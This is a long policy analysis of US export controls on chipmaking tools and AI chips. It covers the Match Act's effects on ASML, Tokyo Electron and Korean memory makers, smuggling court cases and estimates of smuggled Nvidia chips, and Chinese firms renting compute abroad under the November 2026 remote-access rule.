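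| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required; standard of review unclear |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, sponsors also dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, a market that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate. Existing US rules still restrict shipments of these tools to advanced factories.

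In June, Baumgartner proposed an amendment to the defence bill that was close to the committee's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) added a requirement to consult allies when drawing up the lists. The Senate's amendment kept the shorter deadline.

The House and Senate bills differ in ways that could affect the outcome, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. If Trump signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the Senate timetable and until 17 August under the House committee's. The longest extensions would move the Senate deadline to 17 August and the House deadline to 16 October. The Senate bill also gives an administration more room to avoid a confrontation, because officials can act against an ally only after finding that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would do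 harm.

The length of the deadline in the final text was not yet public on 4 December. Eastland reported that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. How BIS reviews those applications could matter more than the ban on new scanners, because China already has hundreds of DUV machines. Chinese factories could keep making 7-nanometre chips with them if BIS approved most applications, but if it refused most, the effect would be close to that of the original bills.

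### The Dutch case against the bill

On 25 November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the Match Act. The Dutch government questions Washington's authority to restrict exports from other countries, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). It shares the security concern but wants to judge each licence application separately. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament in June that this was better than generally refusing exports to designated countries.

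China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Most of the fall in China's share would come from sales growth in other countries. ASML's total sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, including about €9.5 billion from China. For 2026 it forecasts €44 billion to €45 billion, including about €9 billion from China, according to *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de.

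IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is close to an upper limit because foreign-owned factories in China could keep buying, the mandatory list does not include the simpler DUV machines that work without water, and BIS may license some servicing. ASML also expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity, so it could sell some of the machines to other customers. But it could not easily switch DUV capacity to the EUV machines that AI chipmakers most want, and other customers could not replace the income from servicing machines already in China.

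ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The concern is as reasonable for machines as for chips, but China was already trying to replace ASML before the bill existed, and its companies are furthest behind in lithography. Under a ban, SMIC would probably lose several years of expansion before any Chinese scanner could make up for it.

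The sponsors reply that partial controls have failed and countrywide ones have worked. The House Select Committee points to EUV, which the allies kept out of China altogether, and notes that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without the listed machines and parts, and was unlikely to be able to for years. The comparison with EUV is weaker than it looks, because China had no EUV machines to maintain or copy when the Dutch licence lapsed, whereas its factories have used immersion scanners for years.

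The sponsors also argue that it is unfair for allied companies to do work that American law forbids American companies to do. That difference does exist for servicing advanced factories, but American firms still do substantial business in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Opponents in the United States think a fixed requirement would weaken Trump's bargaining position. Amuse on X imagines the Dutch offering to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced factories in return for continued sales to older factories. Trump might prefer that to a slower, wider ban, but the law might not let him accept it. However, the Dutch would have less reason to make such an offer without the threat of a deadline.

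Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If it passes, the Dutch government intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. The European Union has also objected to the bill. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit it to equipment for advanced chips. That would suit the Dutch, but it would leave out the older factories that the sponsors most want to reach.

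### Japan's position

Japan also has a lot to lose, although ASML gets more attention. China provided more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in each of the two years to March 2025, a larger share than it provided of ASML's sales in 2025. Tokyo Electron's sales to China were about 1 trillion yen in the second of those years. The company sells deposition and etching tools and leads the world in machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. Factories usually install these coating machines next to a scanner, so a ban on immersion scanners would reduce sales of the coating machines too.

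Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells more than a few immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware lists Nikon's NSR-S631E among the machines that the countrywide ban would cover. The ban's effect on Gigaphoton's laser business would depend on how officials treated components.

The argument about Chinese substitution is also stronger for Japan than for the Netherlands, because Chinese competition threatens Tokyo Electron more immediately than ASML. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard required for advanced chips, although they work more slowly and Chinese companies could not replace all the Japanese machines quickly. A customer that loses access to Tokyo Electron may therefore find a tolerable substitute and never return. Dropping the ban on cryogenic etching tools helped Tokyo Electron, which can still seek permission to sell them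 to factories that don't belong to any of the named companies.

Neither government would comment publicly on the bill in April, according to Tom's Hardware. The Dutch have since campaigned against it, while any Japanese objections seem to have stayed mostly private. Japan depends on the United States for its defence and has reasons to fear a stronger Chinese military, so an open quarrel with Washington is less attractive. It also depends on Chinese minerals, and in 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned that they might restrict supplies if Japan tightened its controls on selling and servicing chipmaking tools.

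Japan's best way to avoid American control of its companies would be to adopt matching rules before the deadline. Its own trade ministry could then keep control of licensing, but Japan would bear the commercial cost whether or not it adopted the rules. The House committee's version expressly forbids officials to use the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

### South Korean factories in China

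Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. Estimates in 2025 suggested that Samsung made at least 30 percent of its flash memory in Xi'an, and that SK Hynix made a similar or larger share of its working memory in Wuxi. Both companies use American tools and make chips advanced enough to fall under the October 2022 rules.

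BIS did not want to damage two allied companies that supply much of the world's memory. In October 2022 it let them keep importing equipment for a year. In October 2023 it replaced that one-year permission with an indefinite one called validated end-user status, which let suppliers send approved tools to a named factory without a licence for each shipment. The status did not cover EUV machines.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year, saying the arrangement had given foreign companies an advantage over American ones. BIS planned to grant licences that would let the factories keep operating but not expand or upgrade their technology, and it expected about 1,000 extra applications a year. Many of these would have been for routine parts, and a late part can stop a production line.

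The two governments reached a compromise before the status expired. In December 2025 the United States approved equipment for both companies' Chinese factories for all of 2026. The companies did not need a licence for each shipment, but they would have to reapply each year. The annual system avoids most of the paperwork but lets Washington change the terms each year, which makes long-term investment riskier.

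A memory factory gradually loses value if it cannot upgrade, because newer processes fit more data on each wafer, which lowers the cost of storing it. Samsung and SK Hynix could respond by making older products in China and building their advanced lines in South Korea. Moving production would take years and a lot of money, and a sudden cut in output from their Chinese factories would make memory scarcer for American buyers too. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds supply.

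The Match Act would probably help Samsung and SK Hynix more than it would hurt them, because it would restrict their main Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC, much more severely. The original bills exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, so the countrywide ban would not cut off the two companies' factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. Samsung and SK Hynix would still need BIS's permission for their tools, and a factory would lose the exemption if they sold it to a Chinese company. The exemption would also not cover any new factory they built in China after the bill became law.

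## Smuggled chips and front companies: routes, court cases and estimates

Some chips that BIS would refuse to license still reach China. *'I need to be more careful'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Court papers describe several of the routes in detail. The total number of smuggled chips is much harder to establish, because successful smugglers leave little public evidence.

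### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks legal, so smugglers need a buyer outside China with a believable reason to order AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, describes two likely methods. Shell companies can buy small lots from resellers, or a working cloud company can buy large lots directly from a server maker and send some of them on to China.

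The buyer's stated business is sometimes unconvincing. In a Tampa, Florida, case, prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The goods then go to a transit country. Until November 2026 most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could receive AI servers without an American licence, so a shipment could leave Los Angeles with shipping documents that looked valid. The documents name the front company as the final user or misdescribe the goods. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys.

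Chinese law does not ban the sale of the chips once they are in the country. Universities and research institutes have bought restricted chips through public contracts, some as recently as November 2026, according to GZERO Media.

The profits can be large. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists one order that cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's prices and sold for $103 million. At that markup, a trader could lose almost half the shipments and still break even, before other costs.

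### Cases in American courts

The Justice Department had brought roughly six smuggling cases by December 2026, by GZERO Media's count. It announced one of the largest, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. Prosecutors say the network in that case smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the network used stand-in buyers and US warehouses, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, and declared the chips as generic computer parts.

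Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, says 1,776 H100s from this case probably reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by another case on its list, those chips would have cost about $44 million. The $160 million therefore probably includes many chips that never arrived, or whose arrival prosecutors cannot show.

Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, but American policy has complicated the rest of the case. Hours after the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Prosecutors reply that nobody had a licence to sell them there at the time of the alleged scheme. That should settle the legal question, but a jury may wonder how dangerous the exports were. The judge has postponed the trial without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia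 Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*.

The biggest case concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as though for its own use. Many allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's site in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

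The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them ended up in China, because the company could not have stored or used so many machines. They have put a value only on those that reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels.

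Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 9 October 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask him to, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or the value of the servers that reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the court had moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, while EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it has cut ties with all three men.

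On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). A grand jury had indicted him two days earlier. According to the indictment, as reported in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), Lui's company sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. In one alleged transaction, he ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer based in China. No court has tried these allegations.

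At the price paid for each of those 27 machines, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. One mid-sized American reseller could have supplied more than half as many chips as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and two years passed before the case became public.

### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged a group that included one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees. They allegedly certified that 130 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips would stay in Taiwan. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that 74 left Taiwan by routes that included Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, whose papers listed Japan as the destination. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly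 $40 million.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists fewer defendants than Stan does, probably because eight people face charges of forgery and breach of trust over the servers, while a ninth is accused separately of siphoning money from a distributor.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Two entries in Epoch AI's list add up to the same amount and cover about 15,600 H100s. In both places prosecutors relied on ordinary offences of dishonesty. They have to show that the buyers lied to a supplier or an official, which is easier than tracing each server to its user in China.

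### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Trade records reviewed by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

The missing 50,000 chips may have an innocent explanation. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could have sold others to a buyer outside China, and import records may count a server twice if its owner moves it between countries. But Outlook India's *'Our Chips Are Being Smuggled'* reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had obstructed some checks and had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff see every box.

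The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to an official statement described by MeriTalk. Singapore looked into suspected false declarations by a former Megaspeed executive and found insufficient evidence of an offence.

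Megaspeed's ownership matters as well as the location of its chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were based in China, Nvidia's suppliers would have needed licences to sell to it even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). One of the six belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" (NextShark, *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors had not charged it as of early December 2026.

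Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, pointed out that the new entries lack the usual footnote extending a listing to foreign-made goods. BIS replied in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that nobody may now send Megaspeed an advanced AI chip without a licence, wherever it was made. BIS appears to be right about AI chips, because the advanced-chip foreign direct product rule already covers every destination. Without the footnote, though, Megaspeed could still be free to buy other foreign-made equipment.

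The listing probably has little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new chips. Nvidia had not sold to the company for 17 months, and four days before the listing BIS began requiring licences for most sales of AI chips to buyers in Singapore and Malaysia.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

Huawei obtained a large supply of processors without smuggling finished chips. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

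American officials have reportedly put the number of dies at more than 2 million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them and does about four-fifths as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If every die had ended up in a working 910C, Huawei would have gained the equivalent of some 800,000 H100s. The real number must be lower because some dies fail during packaging and each processor needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. Even so, a single deceived supplier may have given China computing power comparable to that of all the smuggled Nvidia chips.

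A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, sees a customer's design but may not know who will use the chips. Before 2025 it could largely rely on what the designer told it. In January 2025 BIS introduced its presumption that advanced processors are restricted AI chips and required foundries to report more about sales to newer customers. Under these rules, a foundry could not have relied on Sophgo's word alone.

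### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many Nvidia chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It made two estimates, one from chips that went missing abroad and one from the number of sellers in China, and combined them. Its figures exclude the TSMC dies and Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

The first estimate starts with a list of public allegations covering about 157,000 chips. Many of these were newer models more powerful than the H100, so the total is equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89 percent of that total, and no court has decided either.

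Epoch AI discounts these allegations before using them. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then takes off about another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Finally it adjusts for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = discounted allegations ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

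Epoch AI calls this share the detection rate and uses 25 percent as its central assumption, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain number at random from a range. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

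A rough calculation by hand shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 191,000. Removing 20 percent leaves 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25 percent gives 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's median. A detection rate of 80 percent would give 190,000, and 10 percent would give 1.5 million, so changing this rate alone covers almost the whole interval. Epoch AI gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

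The comparison with tax evasion is loose. A 25 percent detection rate means that for every chip in a known case, three others crossed the border in cases nobody has found. That is plausible for orders of a few hundred chips, but several more schemes the size of Super Micro's would be harder to hide. But Epoch AI compiled its list before prosecutors charged Lui over shipments from 2023 and 2024. His case shows that large schemes can stay out of public view for years, although its roughly 8,500 chips would add only about 3 percent to the list.

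The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. For that year Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges is roughly 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass such sellers, which raises the figure to about 145,000. The possibility of a few very large sellers raises it further.

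This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weaknesses are that sellers may advertise chips they don't have and two brokers may count the same order.

### Why the combined figure is higher than expected

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, which have medians of 530,000 and 700,000, giving more weight to the first because court papers support it better. The result is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of the two medians (615,000) even though the lower estimate has more weight. The interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

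The reason is that both estimates are skewed, since a total can be very high but cannot fall below zero. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, not their medians. Suppose each method could give only 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, all equally likely, so that each has a median of 500,000. Drawing one answer from each method gives nine possible pairs. The five pairs that include at least one 1.4 million average 800,000 or more, so the median of the nine averages is 800,000.

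Averaging also narrows the interval. In the example, each method has a one in three chance of giving 1.4 million, but the average is that high only if both do, which happens one time in nine. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they are not fully independent because both use press reports and some of the same cases. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

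If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two estimates at random for each trial, the median would have been between 530,000 and 700,000. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the detection rate. Smuggled chips would be about a third of China's AI computing power at 660,000 and more than half at 1.6 million.

### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It based its model on the two buying methods described above. Its researchers also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called those data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, started with the CNAS figure to estimate smuggling in 2025.

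The table gives Epoch AI's medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The medians for single years do not add up exactly to the totals.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
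| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in the chips' computing power than in their number. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The evidence better supports Epoch AI's assumption, because the *Financial Times* found in mid-2025 that the B200 was the most widely available model on the Chinese black market, and most of the missing Megaspeed chips also seem to be of that generation.

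The three estimates are not fully independent, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method and several of its assumptions for its count of sellers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three figures are wrong in the same direction.

Evidence from data centre construction would be more independent. Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Bloomberg's sources said US officials now believe smugglers have brought in at least that many. A plan to install chips does not prove that the operators have them. A minimum of 115,000 is consistent with all three estimates and well below 211,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for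 the two years, so it does not establish which estimate is closest.

### Trade and purchase records

Customs statistics could offer another test. A server sent from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's exports and China's imports. Smuggling could make China's figure larger, because a smuggler who lies to Malaysian customs about the destination has little reason to lie in China, where the trade is legal.

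Such a gap can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in export figures. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. A gap would therefore be a reason to investigate particular shipments, but it wouldn't measure the value of smuggled goods.

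C4ADS examined individual records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each, close to the price of one of Lui's servers. Chinese government records also showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases were often hard to spot because they were part of much larger contracts.

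These sums are far smaller than the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and a careful smuggler would not name them. Its study is good evidence that the routes exist and that state institutions use them, but it provides very little evidence of the total amount smuggled.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia has never faced charges over smuggling and says it has followed the law. Huang told the Senate committee that the company had not knowingly diverted any chips and that leaks occurred far down a complicated supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

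Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies or resellers, so it is often several steps removed from the final user. That distance is a weaker defence for Nvidia in the case of Megaspeed, which Epoch AI believes bought some of its chips directly from Nvidia and which belonged to Nvidia's partner programme. If a court upholds the Taiwanese charges against an Nvidia employee, the problem would also involve Nvidia's own staff.

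Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the front company in the Super Micro case, reportedly a start-up in Bangkok, did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres. Nvidia answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America rather than a warning sign, and that start-ups use servers to raise money for buildings. New cloud companies often order chips before they have anywhere to put them, so a missing building is weak evidence of smuggling at the time of sale. The evidence is much stronger if the buyer keeps ordering for a year and still has nowhere to install the machines.

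Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, quotes a spokesman who said that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled parts and that the company refuses to support or repair restricted products. Losing that support must make smuggled chips less useful, especially in a large cluster where parts fail every day. The Taiwanese group allegedly moved servers by ordinary export methods, with forklifts and shipping containers, although Huang used to say that they were too big to smuggle.

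The company has also said that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled Nvidia hardware. But some have paid twice the manufacturer's price for it, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips worked just as well for them.

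## Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without bringing any into China. It can send its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia or Japan and get back a trained model, or answers for its users. Until November 2026 much of this was lawful, or at least BIS had not tried to stop it.

The US rules were written for goods that move. Renting out a chip changes neither its location nor its owner, so BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR.

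Chinese companies have used foreign data centres in two ways. Some buy and run chips through a foreign subsidiary. Others rent time on chips that someone else owns. American law has treated the two very differently, even though the servers and the work may be identical.

### Chips bought by a foreign subsidiary

The chip controls of October 2022 depended on destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could generally buy chips that its parent could not. BIS ended this in November 2023 by requiring a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.

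BIS later made it less clear whether exporters needed licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers. As Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the licence requirement to a different part of the EAR. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and an exporter could have taken this to include the relocated requirement. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule.

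Critics complained that the requirement had gone unenforced, and the reminder partly supported them. In it, BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. Hogan Lovells takes this to include chips that arrived without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A company that had bought chips improperly could therefore keep using them for the time being, while a more careful competitor had gone without.

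### Chips rented from someone else

The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not expressly say whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data centre was "for" the Chinese customer who rented it. Companies generally assumed it wasn't, and data centres spread across Southeast Asia partly to meet Chinese demand.

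The main limit on renting chips was on what they were used for. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a BIS policy statement of May 2025 about supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called this a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could be put on the Entity List. Renting chips to train an ordinary chatbot still seemed to be allowed.

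BIS now says that some of these rentals needed a licence all along. According to WilmerHale, BIS states in the November 2026 rule that the older requirement already applied to chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half the computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A Malaysian firm that filled a building with H100s for one Chinese tenant in 2024 could face penalties, even though its lawyers had probably approved the deal. BIS can argue that its old advice concerned the rental service, while the violation was shipping the chips. The distinction is narrow, and a court might ask why BIS took three years to make it.

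### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

ByteDance is the best-known customer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Some of that, he said, belonged to American companies that were probably serving ByteDance and others, and a lot belonged to ByteDance itself and other Chinese companies.

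The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia, mostly in data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. Smaller companies did the same. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. They carried suitcases full of hard drives because their training data was too large to send over the internet.

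Some of this computing would have been done abroad anyway. Most of TikTok's users are outside China and it needs servers near them, so chips that rank its videos in Singapore are not necessarily a substitute for chips that ByteDance couldn't import.

Published estimates of Chinese companies' cloud use range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lowest figure is about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Renting may therefore have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, and far more if the true figure is near the middle of the range.

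The range is so wide because nobody outside the companies can see the contracts. A rental leaves only an invoice, without the customs record that a smuggled server may leave. Analysts have to start with something they can observe, such as a country's data-centre capacity, and guess the rest.

Estimates of how many chips Chinese customers use in Malaysia's 3 gigawatts of data centres depend heavily on assumptions. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If AI chips use a fifth of the capacity and Chinese customers use half of those chips, they have about 210,000 H100s. If AI chips use three-fifths, Chinese customers use four-fifths of those, and newer models do 50% more work for the same electricity, they have the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. None of these assumptions is absurd, yet the second estimate is about seven times the first. Analysts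 must also decide whether to count chips that run recommendation systems, and whether a customer with the right to use 10,000 chips uses them all.

The top of the range looks unlikely, because nine million H100-equivalents would need roughly 9 to 13 gigawatts, three to four times the capacity that Patel described in Malaysia.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale see this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's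 *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text.

The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain foreign data centres. It applies if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 covered countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

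Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance scores. The limit counts only the computing power available to the restricted companies, so a huge data centre can still have a small Chinese customer. TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), converts the limit to about 750 H100s. The next table shows the same conversion for three chips.

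| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
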